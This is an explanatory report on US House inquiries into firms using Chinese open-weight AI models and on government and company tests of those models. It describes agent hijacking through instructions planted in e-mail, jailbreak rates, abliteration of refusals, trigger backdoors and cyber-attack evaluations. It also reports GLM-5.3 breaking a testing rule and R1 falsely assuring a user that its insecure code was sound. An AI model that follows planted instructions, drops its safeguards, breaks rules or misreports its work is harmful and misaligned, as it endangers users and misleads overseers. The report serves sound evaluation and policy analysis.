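Cursor declined to comment. Airbnb told CNBC that its AI work ran overwhelmingly on American models, and that it used a limited number of Chinese ones only through approved providers based in the US. This sounds different from Chesky's statement in October that the company was "relying a lot" on Qwen. Airbnb may have changed its mix of models since then, or it may have been counting something else, such as all its internal uses of AI. Accounts of its statement include no figures.

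The specific limits in the story came mostly from two analysts, who were sceptical of a ban. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, pointed out that anyone can download these models and that a ban could conflict with the First Amendment, the constitutional protection of free speech. Daniel Remler of the Center for a New American Security, another think tank, thought the administration might worry about harming startups and weakening support for open-source AI in general. Both considered two other measures more workable:

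- **Procurement rules.** The government could discourage its suppliers from using Chinese AI. A firm that sells software to a federal agency might then have to choose between Qwen and the contract. The rule would do little about a company that sells nothing to the government.
- **Publishing what officials know about the risks.** Companies would remain free to use the models, but they could no longer plausibly say that nobody had warned them.

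Parts of the administration wanted to go further. Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026) reported on 20 July that in 2025 the Commerce Department had considered adding several Chinese laboratories to its Entity List. According to a source close to the administration, this would have effectively barred Americans from accessing them without a licence. The release of Moonshot's Kimi K3 in mid-July had revived such efforts.

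### The letter to DoorDash

On 6 July, two days before the NVDB notice, DoorDash co-founder Andy Fang posted on X that the company's code reviewer gave its lower-level work to Kimi K2.6. On 22 July the White House science office accused Moonshot of covert distillation, which Moonshot denied through Chinese media, according to ComplexDiscovery. On 31 July the chairmen wrote to DoorDash and cited Fang's post.

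All three companies' use of Chinese models was already public. Two had boasted about how well the models worked for them, and an outsider had discovered the third's use. Engadget noted that Coinbase's chief executive, Brian Armstrong, had also posted about his company's use of two Chinese models, but the committees do not seem to have announced a letter to Coinbase. The inquiry therefore covered only selected examples and could not show how common such use was.

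The questions to DoorDash were more technical than those in April. The House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China asked for a list of every Chinese model that DoorDash had tried or used since the start of 2025, including the source of each copy and the digital fingerprint DoorDash had used to check it. They asked for the methods behind the coding benchmark on which Kimi had done well. They also wanted tests for "trigger dependent" behaviour, in which a model works normally until a certain word or situation appears. For any test DoorDash had not run, they asked whether it had considered the test irrelevant, relied on someone else's test or accepted the risk.

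The chairmen asked DoorDash for its plan to replace Kimi if it had to, for example because new restrictions cut off access, and for any reassessment since 22 July.

The chairmen's tone had also changed by July. In April they had written that American firms using these models were "importing an architecture designed to serve the Chinese state". In July they conceded that evidence of distillation would not by itself show that a model contained malicious code or compromised weights. They noted that in June the Department of War had listed Alibaba, an investor in Moonshot, as a Chinese military company, but said the listing didn't prohibit private companies from using Moonshot's models. They proposed safeguards for sensitive uses and stronger American alternatives, but not a general ban.

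What the committees had heard since April probably explains some of this. The House Committee on Homeland Security described its discussions with Airbnb and Anysphere as productive. According to the committee's *ICYMI* (2026), a witness named Cable testified at the June hearing that companies choose Chinese models for their performance and that the United States had no frontier open-weight models. By July the committees were also examining whether the country had an adequate open-weight strategy, so that companies would not have to choose between cheap Chinese models and expensive or "restricted" American ones.

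The US government had itself restricted Anthropic's newest models in June, and Engadget cited a Nikkei Asia report that linked their suspension to a surge of American interest in Chinese models.

Publicity from the House Select Committee on China remained harsher than the letter. Its *House Committees Investigate DoorDash's Use of Chinese AI*, subtitled "A Recipe for Risk", said without qualification that the models lack guardrails against misuse.

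In response, a DoorDash spokesperson told CNBC that the company supports American AI leadership and wants AI to benefit "Main Street, not just the biggest companies". The spokesperson said DoorDash looked forward to discussing its safe use of AI, including American frontier models and open-weight models, with the committees. The statement didn't mention Kimi, Moonshot or China.

### What the committees could do

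All three letters were requests. ComplexDiscovery, which covers legal technology, noted that the letter to DoorDash did not compel the company to hand over anything or attend a briefing, and that some early headlines had made this unclear. The committees apparently didn't need their subpoena power. Smalley (2026) reported in November, in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, that all three companies eventually briefed them.

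Tolomia (2026) noted in *House lawmakers are pressing DoorDash to explain its use* that some government agencies had banned Chinese models such as DeepSeek from their own systems, but private companies remained free to use them. The committees could publish their findings and recommend laws, but they could not restrict companies' use of the models themselves.

A request can still put considerable pressure on a company. DoorDash had two weeks to gather seven categories of records, some going back 19 months, and a third week to prepare staff from engineering, purchasing and legal or compliance review. A company that had never tested its Chinese model would have had to admit this or leave the question unanswered. Other companies could read the letters and decide that saving some money on tokens wasn't worth the trouble, or at least that their executives should stop posting about it, but it is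 hard to tell how many did. As of 17 August, neither DoorDash nor the committees had said publicly whether the company had delivered any documents.

### Objections from China and from American business

Chinese commentators called the inquiry politically driven. In Global Times' *US lawmakers' request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), Xiang Ligang, who heads a Beijing technology industry association, described it as "brazen interference" in normal business decisions and said it could raise costs for American companies and consumers. Li Yong of the China Society for WTO Studies said American politicians were partly protecting leading US AI firms, whose high prices depend on the belief that their models are the best.

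The warning about costs is reasonable, because the chairmen themselves accepted that Chinese models can be cheaper, and a company that gave them up under pressure might well pay more. But "interference" is a strong word for a letter that a company could legally have declined to answer.

Li's charge of protectionism has some support. The April letters relied heavily on accusations by OpenAI and Anthropic, which compete with the Chinese laboratories, and in May Anthropic gave members of the Homeland Security committee a private demonstration of its Mythos model. But the chairmen also wanted more American open-weight models. Good ones would take business from OpenAI and Anthropic as well, so protecting those two companies' profits was probably not the chairmen's only concern.

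American critics mostly objected to a possible ban. In the ten days before the DoorDash letter, startup founders urged President Trump not to shut off Chinese open-weight models, and large technology companies defended open weights in general. The chairmen's letter cited press reports of both. The Washington Examiner opinion article *China blows past America on AI* (2026) warned in its headline that Congress might stop the United States from catching up. It described Silicon Valley as overwhelmingly opposed to White House and congressional proposals to ban or severely limit such models.

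These critics had reason to worry about the administration, but their arguments apply less well to the inquiry. The chairmen had not proposed a ban, and in their July letter they shared much of the critics' reasoning about cost and choice. A startup founder could still reasonably fear that an investigation into "risks" would lead to restrictions.

Others wanted Washington to be tougher. TechCentral.ie's *Trump administration under pressure from all sides over Chinese AI surge* (2026) reported on 24 July that lobbyists were urging the White House to treat open models as a security threat instead of legitimate competition. Nobody prominent seems to have criticized the House inquiry as too weak, perhaps because people who wanted a ban knew that two committees couldn't impose one.

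### Where the Democrats stood

Only the Republican chairmen signed the letters, which referred companies to the majority's staff. Copies went to the committees' senior Democrats, Bennie Thompson of Mississippi on Homeland Security and Ro Khanna of California on the Select Committee. Neither appears to have publicly supported or opposed the inquiry before the end of August.

Both criticized the Trump administration's work on AI security. Thompson (2026), in *Subcommittee Hearing Statement of Ranking Member Bennie G. Thompson*, called in June for government and industry to cooperate closely against AI-enabled hacking, and worried that the administration was not capable of this.

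Khanna had generally been less hawkish on China than the Select Committee's other members. He voted in 2024 against a bill to force ByteDance to sell TikTok, and visited China in September 2025, according to The Star's *TikTok-ban critic with ‘economic patriotism’ agenda to lead Democrats* (2026). But he took the risks of Chinese models seriously. At an April hearing on Chinese AI, he asked witnesses whether the Commerce Department's AI institute needed strengthening, according to the committee Democrats' *Ranking Member Khanna and Select Committee Democrats Question Witnesses*.

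That institute, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), tests Chinese models for the government. On 13 August Khanna told Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick in a letter that CAISI had no permanent director and had stopped publishing results on propaganda and censorship in Chinese models. *Khanna Raises Alarm Over Center for AI Standards and Innovation* (House Select Committee on the CCP Democrats, 2026) summarises the letter, which asked why the White House had removed two of the institute's leaders and whether officials had blocked it from publishing its assessments.

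The complaint also mattered for the Republicans' inquiry, because in April the chairmen had relied on CAISI's tests for two of their main claims, that DeepSeek's models were easy to misuse and that leading Chinese models repeated the Communist Party's positions far more often than American models did. Without new results on propaganda, the chairmen would have had to rely on findings from September 2025 about models that Chinese laboratories had since replaced. Khanna gave Lutnick until 1 September to say whether CAISI would test future Chinese models for propaganda.

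## What tests show about the risks of Chinese open-weight models

Self-hosting protects a company's data, but most of the other alleged risks come from the model's training and remain wherever it runs. Tests confirm some of them, most clearly in the models DeepSeek released in 2025. Newer Chinese models do better in some respects, and American open-weight models share many of these problems.

| Alleged risk | Does self-hosting remove it? | Do American open-weight models share it? |
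|---|---|---|
| User data reaches China | Almost entirely | No |
| Planted instructions take over an agent | No | Yes, to varying degrees |
| The model helps with harmful requests | No | Yes, once someone strips the safeguards |
| Political words lead to insecure code | No | Unclear |
| Answers favour the Communist Party | No | Not this slant, but possibly others |
| A hidden trigger changes behaviour | No | Possible in any model |
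| Criminals gain hacking ability | No | Yes, in proportion to the model's ability |

### Data reaching China

The risk that a Chinese developer will pass users' data to the Chinese authorities applies to the developer's own app or API. No benchmark can measure how often this happens, because outsiders can see that text goes to a server but not who reads it there. Concern about this risk is based mainly on Chinese law and on the path the data takes.

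Self-hosting a model keeps users' questions from reaching its developer. *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), covers a model from Zhipu, which calls itself Z.ai outside China. For its tests, CAISI downloaded Zhipu's and DeepSeek's weights from Hugging Face and ran them on its own cloud servers. It never used the developers' APIs, so neither company received its questions.

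A self-hosted model can still leak data if it works as an agent and an outsider tricks it into sending the data away.

### Instructions planted in documents

Suppose a travel company's AI assistant can read and send e-mail. Someone posing as a guest e-mails it an instruction to forward recent bookings to a certain address. The assistant receives the company's instructions and this message as text in the same request, and it may follow both. CAISI calls this agent hijacking and treats it as a danger for AI agents regardless of who made the model.

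In September 2025 CAISI compared three DeepSeek models (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) with four American ones. Agents using the DeepSeek models were 12 times as likely as those using the American models to follow planted instructions, according to GovConExec. In simulations, they often sent phishing e-mails or gave away login details.

Zhipu's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did much better. CAISI gave it a simulated workspace and hid attacks in e-mails, calendar events and documents, with four malicious tasks. For each combination, CAISI picked the most effective of 31 publicly known attacks. None of them worked on GLM-5.2.

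A developer can train a model to resist attacks that are already public, so CAISI also used an automated system that kept generating new ones for each model. GLM-5.2 appeared to resist these longer than the other open-weight models did, but not as long as the closed American ones. This second test is weaker evidence for the ranking because it covered only one malicious task and one place to hide the attack, with five runs.

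The House chairmen claim that Qwen must share DeepSeek's weaknesses because both developers are under the same Chinese rules. Zhipu is also under those rules, so the result counts against their claim.

Restricting the agent helps against this attack, because an assistant that cannot send messages to unknown addresses cannot forward bookings to them, even if it tries to follow the planted instruction. Self-hosting doesn't help, since the attack arrives in ordinary e-mail.

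### Help with harmful requests

Developers train models to refuse certain requests, such as writing a phishing e-mail. A jailbreak is a prompt worded to get around these refusals. In the 2025 evaluation, DeepSeek's models complied with 94% of malicious requests that used a jailbreak, while the American models complied with 8%, according to GovConExec. TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* gives ranges of 95–100% and 5–12%. The two accounts probably draw on different parts of the evaluation.

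One of the four American models was gpt-oss, whose weights OpenAI has published. If TechRepublic's range for American models includes it, a developer can publish a model's weights and still train it to refuse well.

GLM-5.2 gave mixed results again. CAISI gave it 30 openly malicious hacking requests, first plainly and then with the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks. It refused most of them both times, and the jailbreaks tended to make its answers less detailed. But it never refused when CAISI ran it as an agent on ten tasks that involved building attacks on vulnerable software, without stating a criminal purpose. It answered more sensitive biology questions than the American models and fewer than the other Chinese ones. The biology test measured whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were correct.

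The safeguards on Moonshot's Kimi K3 seem to have been no stricter. They did not block offensive hacking work in a joint evaluation by CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

#### How far to trust the comparison

The main weakness of CAISI's 2026 comparison is that the American and Chinese models did not have the same protection. The closed American models ran with their developers' system-level safeguards, which can include separate programs that screen requests. The Chinese models ran without any, because a company that self-hosts them gets none unless it adds its own. CAISI disclosed this, and the comparison is a sensible way to advise a bank that is choosing between Claude and its own copy of GLM-5.2. It is much weaker evidence about whether Chinese laboratories train their models worse than American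 ones do, because an American open-weight model on the bank's servers would also lack these safeguards, and the bank could put a filter in front of either model.

The tests are also small. With 30 requests, one changed answer moves the result by more than three percentage points. CAISI keeps several of its benchmarks private, which prevents developers from training on them but also prevents outsiders from repeating those tests. It warned that testing through a developer's own API might give different results, especially for security and safeguards.

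CAISI is part of the Commerce Department, whose head, Howard Lutnick, said the 2025 results showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". Readers may reasonably suspect a political motive. The GLM-5.2 assessment is somewhat reassuring because it includes a hijacking result favourable to a Chinese company, which officials are unlikely to have wanted.

#### Removing the safeguards

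Refusals matter less once someone has the weights, because they can use a technique called abliteration to stop the model from refusing requests. CAISI did not test any models altered this way, so it called its results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2.

Good refusals deter casual users and protect a company whose customers try to misuse its chatbot. But a criminal group with some technical skill can remove them from any open-weight model, including American ones such as gpt-oss, and the harm then depends mostly on how capable the model is.

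### Insecure code and political slant

The security company CrowdStrike tested whether politically sensitive words affect the code DeepSeek-R1 writes. For example, a programmer might ask for a payment page and mention that the customer is in Tibet. If the model then writes a less secure page, the customer's data is easier to steal, even though nobody has attacked the model or the programmer.

The researchers combined 50 programming tasks with 121 variations in wording. TechRadar's *DeepSeek took off as an AI superstar a year ago* reports that they ran every combination five times, producing 30,250 answers, and rated each answer from 1 (secure) to 5 (critically vulnerable). To separate the effect of context from that of political terms, they added a neutral context to some variations, a political term to others, and both to the rest.

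R1's answers were vulnerable 19% of the time when requests contained no trigger words, according to HEAL Security. The share rose to 27.2% when the request mentioned an industrial control system based in Tibet, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSeek injects 50% more security bugs when prompted with Chinese political triggers*. The "50%" in that headline is the largest relative increase. The Tibet wording added about eight percentage points.

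Each variation produced 250 answers (50 tasks, five runs), so the difference is roughly 48 vulnerable programs versus 68. Five answers to the same task tend to resemble each other, so the effective sample is smaller than 250. Among 121 variations, a few will also have high rates of vulnerable code by chance. Part of the increase might also come from the mention of an industrial control system. The overall pattern is more convincing than the figure for Tibet alone.

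CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* describes one of the failures, in which R1 was given a prompt that contained trigger words and asked for code to process PayPal payments. R1 wrote secret values directly into the program and handled users' data unsafely, and part of the code was invalid. R1 still assured the user that the code followed PayPal's best practices.

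R1 also refused 45% of requests that involved Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China. It often planned the program in detail in its visible reasoning and then abruptly declined to write it, according to The Hacker News (2025).

CrowdStrike did not think DeepSeek had set out to produce bad code. Cybersecurity Help's *DeepSeek-R1 produces flawed code* quotes CrowdStrike's preferred explanation, "emergent misalignment", in which training a model on one narrow matter changes its behaviour in unrelated ones. DeepSeek may have trained R1 to treat these subjects as bad to satisfy Chinese rules, and the model may then have written worse code whenever they came up. This is plausible, but CrowdStrike inferred it from the model's outputs and had no access to DeepSeek's training records.

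Most American companies never mention Tibet or Falun Gong in a programming request. The baseline matters more to them, because nearly one program in five was vulnerable even without a trigger. Reviewing the code before use addresses both problems. But an organisation of Uyghur exiles would have good reason to avoid R1 altogether.

The study is also limited to R1, a model from January 2025. DeepSeek had moved on to V4 by April 2026, and the R1 results may not apply to V4, Kimi or Qwen.

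The slant also shows in ordinary answers. In its 2025 evaluation, CAISI found that DeepSeek's models repeated Communist Party narratives four times as often as the American models did. That ratio doesn't show how common such answers were, since it could mean 4% against 1% or 80% against 20%. The GLM-5.2 assessment of July 2026 contains no test of political slant, which fits Representative Ro Khanna's complaint in August that CAISI had stopped publishing such results.

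CrowdStrike believes the slant and the effect on code come from training. If so, self-hosting won't remove them, though a company could try to retrain the model on the subjects it cares about. Political bias is also not limited to Chinese models. Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, drew a parallel between DeepSeek and Grok, the American model from Elon Musk's company xAI.

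### Hidden behaviour in the weights

A developer could also deliberately train a model to misbehave when given a particular signal. Researchers call this a backdoor too, but unlike the software backdoors discussed earlier, it does not give anyone access to a computer.

The method is simple in principle. The developer prepares a large set of normal requests with good answers, then adds similar requests that contain a trigger, such as a certain phrase, paired with bad answers. Training on both adjusts the model's weights until the trigger switches it from good answers to bad ones. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* experiment, described earlier, used the year in the prompt as the trigger.

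Ordinary tests can miss such a trigger because the model behaves normally until the trigger appears. If the trigger is a phrase of five words drawn from the 10,000 most common English words, there are 10,000⁵, or 10²⁰, possibilities. A laboratory that tried a million phrases a second would need about three million years to try them all. Nobody can find the trigger by reading the weights either.

CAISI, CrowdStrike and Anthropic do not appear to have published evidence of a planted trigger in any released Chinese model, but this is only weak reassurance because their tests would probably have missed one. CrowdStrike's result comes closest. It found that certain words made R1's code worse, and a customer with a vulnerable website may not care whether DeepSeek intended it. But the effect was a modest change in an average, and someone who planted a trigger would presumably want it to work nearly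 every time. In its first finding on this subject, the House Homeland Security Committee also said only that Chinese models can differ "in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect".

A Chinese laboratory would have reasons not to plant such a trigger. It wouldn't know which companies would use the model, or whether the trigger would reach them. Later training by customers might weaken the effect. If anyone found the trigger, foreign companies would probably stop using the laboratory's models. These reasons make an attempt less likely but don't rule it out, because a government preparing for a serious conflict might accept the drawbacks.

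Self-hosting doesn't remove a trigger already in the weights, but it prevents the developer from adding one later. The company can also limit the damage by using other tools to check the code the model writes and by giving the model few permissions.

American open-weight models carry the same theoretical risk. Anyone who adapts and republishes a model, not just its original developer, could add a trigger. Among Qwen's many derivatives, an obscure one from an unknown uploader may well be more dangerous than Alibaba's original.

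### Hacking ability available to anyone

The risks described so far affect companies that use the models, or their customers, but open-weight models that are good at hacking also endanger people who don't use them. The developer of a closed model can suspend a suspicious account, but Zhipu has no way to cut off a criminal who runs its model on his own server.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* put open models 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in cyber capability through most of 2025. GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro narrowed the gap to between 4 and 7 months. Their general abilities may have been further behind. In the spring of 2026, CAISI estimated that V4-Pro trailed the leading American models by about eight months overall, according to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*.

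Kimi K3, released in July, was stronger than either at hacking. AISI and CAISI had it attack a simulated company network in a long series of steps. It reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models, TechInformed reports. The agencies concluded that K3 could attack small, poorly defended company systems by itself if someone directed it and had already given it a way into the network. In earlier evaluations, four publicly available closed models had completed the whole series.

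#### Zhipu's GLM-5.3

Zhipu announced GLM-5.3 on 14 August 2026 but held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). On its model page, *GLM-5.3*, Zhipu acknowledges that hacking ability developed faster than expected as it extended the later stages of training. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, from DeepLearning.AI, contrasts the two-week delay with the lasting restrictions at OpenAI and Anthropic, which require organisations to register to use the models most capable of hacking.

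Anthropic published its own tests on 29 September. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) compared GLM-5.3 with Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had withheld from general release in April because of its hacking ability. *Open weights, no brakes* (Vonk, 2026) summarises the figures.

| Test | GLM-5.3 | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
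| Complete attacks built on known faults in Chrome's JavaScript engine | 50 of 410 attempts | 56 of 410 attempts |
| Full control gained over open-source programs, 100 tasks | 4% | 6% |

GLM-5.2 and Anthropic's older Claude Opus 4.6 both scored zero on the second test. The differences between GLM-5.3 and Mythos Preview are so small that chance could easily explain them, so Zhipu had roughly matched the withheld model within five months. Both models still failed nearly nine in ten attempts on the first test, but an attacker can let a model try repeatedly and needs only one success.

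In another trial, an Anthropic researcher set GLM-5.3 to work on a popular browser for a day and spent less than an hour supervising it. The model found several previously unknown flaws and combined them into a web page that could read files on a visitor's computer.

Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards with simple techniques in 64% to 100% of cases, depending on the test. The same techniques failed against Claude with its safeguards on. One problem with this comparison is that it sets a downloaded model against a complete commercial service. Removing GLM-5.3's safeguards altogether cost about $1,200, according to Vonk.

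Anthropic competes with Zhipu and had accused it of distillation the same month, so it had an interest in alarming results. But it acknowledged that defenders can also use the model. Its main point also has independent support from CAISI, which had reported on 17 September that GLM-5.3 was the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far.

The testing company Irregular agreed about the ranking but also found clear limits to what GLM-5.3 could do. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Irregular gave the model 13 attack scenarios based on real incidents. GLM-5.3 refused none and completed three at least once, Irregular's best result for an open-weight model. It never completed the other ten. Closed American models began to show similar abilities with GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

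Irregular also had GLM-5.3 look for faults that researchers had planted in open-source programs. In about 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had drawn on code it remembered from training. Closed models also did this. Someone who knows a program's original code can spot an inserted fault without understanding it, so such tests may overstate a model's skill. The same problem could affect any test on well-known public code, including Anthropic's work on Chrome's engine, though it can't explain the discovery of unknown faults in the browser.

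GLM-5.3 repeatedly reproduced remembered code even though Irregular had explicitly forbidden it. This matters even to a company with no interest in hacking, because an agent that breaks a rule to reach the right answer may also ignore an instruction not to touch the customer database.

An American open-weight model as capable as GLM-5.3 would be just as useful to criminals, because they could remove its safeguards in the same way. The American open-weight models available in 2026 appear to have been less capable.

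### The South Korean bank breaches

At the end of September 2026, attackers began stealing customer data from South Korean financial institutions. Smalley (2026), in *South Korean officials believe AI agents were used to hack several banks*, counted at least seven institutions and 68,000 affected people. Among the banks, Shinhan Bank disclosed the largest theft, which included about 25,000 customers' names, phone numbers, incomes and loan limits. KB Kookmin Bank reported 119 affected customers and Hana Bank 89. President Lee Jae Myung said on 6 October that there were signs of AI agents in at least some of the attacks.

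CrowdStrike published the most detailed account of the tools a day later, and the Korea Times' *Chinese-speaking hacker possibly linked to AI-driven attacks on S. Korean banks* (2026) summarises it. The attacker used ARTEX, an open-source Chinese program for penetration testing, in which security staff attack a system to find its weaknesses. ARTEX needs a language model to direct it, and the attacker mainly used DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash. The attacker also used GLM-5.3 and Grok 4.6 in separate sessions of Claude Code.

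Grok, an American model, and Claude Code, another American company's coding tool, were therefore involved alongside the Chinese models. It is less clear whether the Claude model was also involved. According to the newspaper, CrowdStrike found questions to "Claude" about where to sell stolen Korean data. But Claude Code can run on other companies' models through a custom endpoint, so GLM-5.3 or Grok may have answered.

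The House committees cited the breaches as an early warning about Chinese models. The breaches show that criminals had begun to use such models against real banks. They are weaker evidence about GLM-5.3, which played a supporting part, and about open weights in general. Press accounts don't make clear whether the attacker ran DeepSeek's model independently or paid for it through an API. If the attacker used the API, publishing the weights made no difference. No one has shown that the attacks would have failed with an American model or with a skilled person using older tools.

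Nobody had identified the attacker when CrowdStrike published its report. The company judged with "moderate confidence" that the person spoke Chinese and wanted money, citing the use of ARTEX and instructions written in Chinese. In one session the attacker asked for help with a CV for a 26-year-old security researcher who had studied at a university in Guangdong. Lee (2026), in *Korea intensifies efforts to track hackers behind bank cyberattacks*, reports that the attacker had first entered a birth date in September 2007, which would make the person 19. These details may be false, and police had not ruled out an organised group. Most of the 28 network addresses police had traced only hid where the attacks came from.

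South Korea's Financial Services Commission admitted that its response had been inadequate "even in some very basic areas". It is considering looser rules on separating banks' internal networks from the internet, so that banks can use outside AI services to find their weaknesses first. In July, by contrast, China's NVDB recommended tighter limits on outside connections.

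## Other measures by both governments in the second half of 2026

The NVDB notice and the House inquiry both concerned technology from the other country, but most of the two governments' next measures concerned their own technology going abroad. The United States tried to keep its models' abilities and its best chips away from Chinese laboratories, and China drafted export controls that would cover its largest models.

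| Date in 2026 | Measure | What it restricts | Reported link with the July events |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | US-Chinese talks in Chengdu | Nothing | None |
| July | Chinese consultations on limiting foreign access to top models | Possibly exports from China | Analysts tied them to American moves against Chinese models |
| 8 September | Advisory by three US security agencies | Nothing directly, but it aims to reduce what Chinese laboratories get from American models | The House committees later drew on it |
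| 16 October | China's draft export controls | Exports from China | None with the Claude Code warning |
| 16 November | Further American limits on chip sales | Exports to China | None |

### Two sets of talks in July

Officials from the US Commerce Department met Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July. Reuters first reported on 17 November what they had said about distillation, in an article AsiaOne published as *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026). The Americans complained that Chinese developers were collecting the output of leading American models, and warned that some of this could amount to theft of intellectual property. The Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique. It said it was open to acting against actual theft, but made no concrete commitments.

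This was softer than the Chinese commerce ministry's public statement of the same month, which rejected the American accusations as baseless. But the offer involved little commitment as long as the two sides disagreed about what counts as theft. A single unnamed US official described the Chinese position to Reuters, and neither government answered the agency's questions. Reuters gave no exact date, so the talks may have come before or after the NVDB notice of 8 July.

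Chinese authorities also discussed limiting foreign access to the country's most advanced models, including unreleased ones, with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu, according to Reuters. On 22 July, TechRepublic's *China Considers Export Controls on AI Models, Training Data and Chip Technology* (2026) summarised a similar *Financial Times* report, in which the commerce ministry was consulting AI and semiconductor companies about possible controls that would also cover training data and chip designs.

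The Trivium China Podcast, from a research firm that follows Chinese policy, connected these consultations with Washington's efforts to keep Chinese models out. It described the two governments as "squeezing from opposite ends of the pipeline". The comparison is apt, but it doesn't show that Beijing was reacting to Washington. China had its own reasons to hesitate about publishing its best models, because anyone can then use them, including foreign competitors and criminals.

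### The American advisory of 8 September

On 8 September the National Security Agency (NSA), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the FBI accused six Chinese companies of distilling American models on an industrial scale. The six were DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Zhipu. The agencies said the campaigns dated back to at least late 2024 and targeted models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, according to CyberInsider. They also listed the models each company had targeted and described how it had disguised its requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*.

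Anthropic had accused four of these companies by June. Since April, the hidden marker in Claude Code had checked for names or services belonging to all six, and to several companies that the agencies did not name. This overlap could mean that the agencies relied partly on Anthropic's information, or equally that any list of China's leading AI laboratories would include much the same names. Press accounts don't make clear how much of the evidence the agencies gathered themselves.

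The agencies estimated the scale at billions of tokens across millions of exchanges, according to CyberScoop. That estimate is too vague to test Anthropic's February figures, which imply hundreds of billions of tokens under Lambert's assumptions.

They were bolder in interpreting the numbers, calling distillation "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy and treating its scale as a sign that it was a critical part of Chinese industrial policy. The scale is decent evidence of how much the companies wanted American outputs, but much weaker evidence of how much their models improved as a result. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers' work disagreed, calling it one factor alongside engineering, algorithms, data and model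 design.

#### The Chinese government's part

Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026) quotes the agencies as saying that the companies had acted "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a much weaker claim than saying that the government directed them.

In November, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese academic papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents. It found that Beijing encourages distillation to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but it found no instruction in the government documents for companies to distill American models. Such an instruction would be unlikely to appear in a public document, so its absence doesn't rule out private encouragement.

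Some researchers openly reported distilling OpenAI's models, although OpenAI restricts the use of its outputs to develop competing models, with some exceptions. In a November 2024 paper, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model and translating them with another OpenAI model. They used the resulting 10,750 examples, in two languages, to train a version of Alibaba's Qwen. Alibaba researchers reported in April 2025 that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to produce training material for smaller Qwen models.

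These papers support the Chinese argument that distillation is ordinary research practice, though a project that used 10,750 examples is very different from a campaign that used thousands of fake accounts.

#### What the agencies wanted, and the reply

The agencies warned American developers to protect their work, according to Bloomberg's *US Says Alibaba, DeepSeek Have ‘Systematically’ Siphoned AI Models* (2026). CISA said in its announcement, which Manufacturing Business Technology reprinted as *CISA Releases Advisory on China-Based Attacks Targeting AI Companies*, that the advisory was meant to raise awareness of the campaigns. Such an advisory does not penalize the accused companies or place a legal duty on American ones. Anthropic and OpenAI had been trying to block these campaigns for months, so the advisory probably had little practical effect on them. It may have been more useful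 to smaller developers who had never looked for traffic from such campaigns.

The three security agencies' accusations concerned what Chinese laboratories take from American models. They did not cover American companies' use of Chinese models, so Airbnb could keep using Qwen and DoorDash could keep using Kimi. But the agencies had accused the developers of both models by name, which gave cautious legal departments another reason to ask for alternatives.

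China's commerce ministry replied the next day. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026) quotes a spokesperson who called the allegations groundless and without legal basis. The spokesperson described distillation as a neutral technique that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and accused Washington of seeking a monopoly over computing power. The spokesperson also said China would take "resolute countermeasures" if the United States used distillation as a pretext to suppress Chinese AI companies. The reported remarks did not address the alleged fraud.

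The two governments still cooperated that month by setting up a dialogue on advanced AI and a channel for communicating about incidents, according to *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), a Reuters report published by AsiaOne.

### China's draft export controls of 16 October

The July consultations led to a public proposal. China keeps a catalogue of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. On 16 October the commerce and science ministries proposed adding 40 technologies to it, 23 of them in AI and the rest in medicine and solar power. The announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), sorts the AI technologies into large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

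Of the 40 technologies, 14 would go on the prohibited list and 26 on the restricted list. The prohibited AI technologies include:

- large models trained on China's "core data" (核心数据), the most sensitive class of data in Chinese law
- high-performance agents made specifically or mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work, according to Wallstreetcn's *两部门：拟禁止、限制出口人工智能、生物医药、光伏三个领域40项技术* (2026)
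- technology for generating and altering malicious code with AI.

The restricted list includes AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities and, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), voiceprint recognition and some designs for stacked AI chips. Models with more than two trillion parameters would need a licence, according to Caixin's *中国限制或禁止出口AI、生物医药和光伏三领域共40项技术* (2026). This is the item that matters most to foreign users of Chinese models.

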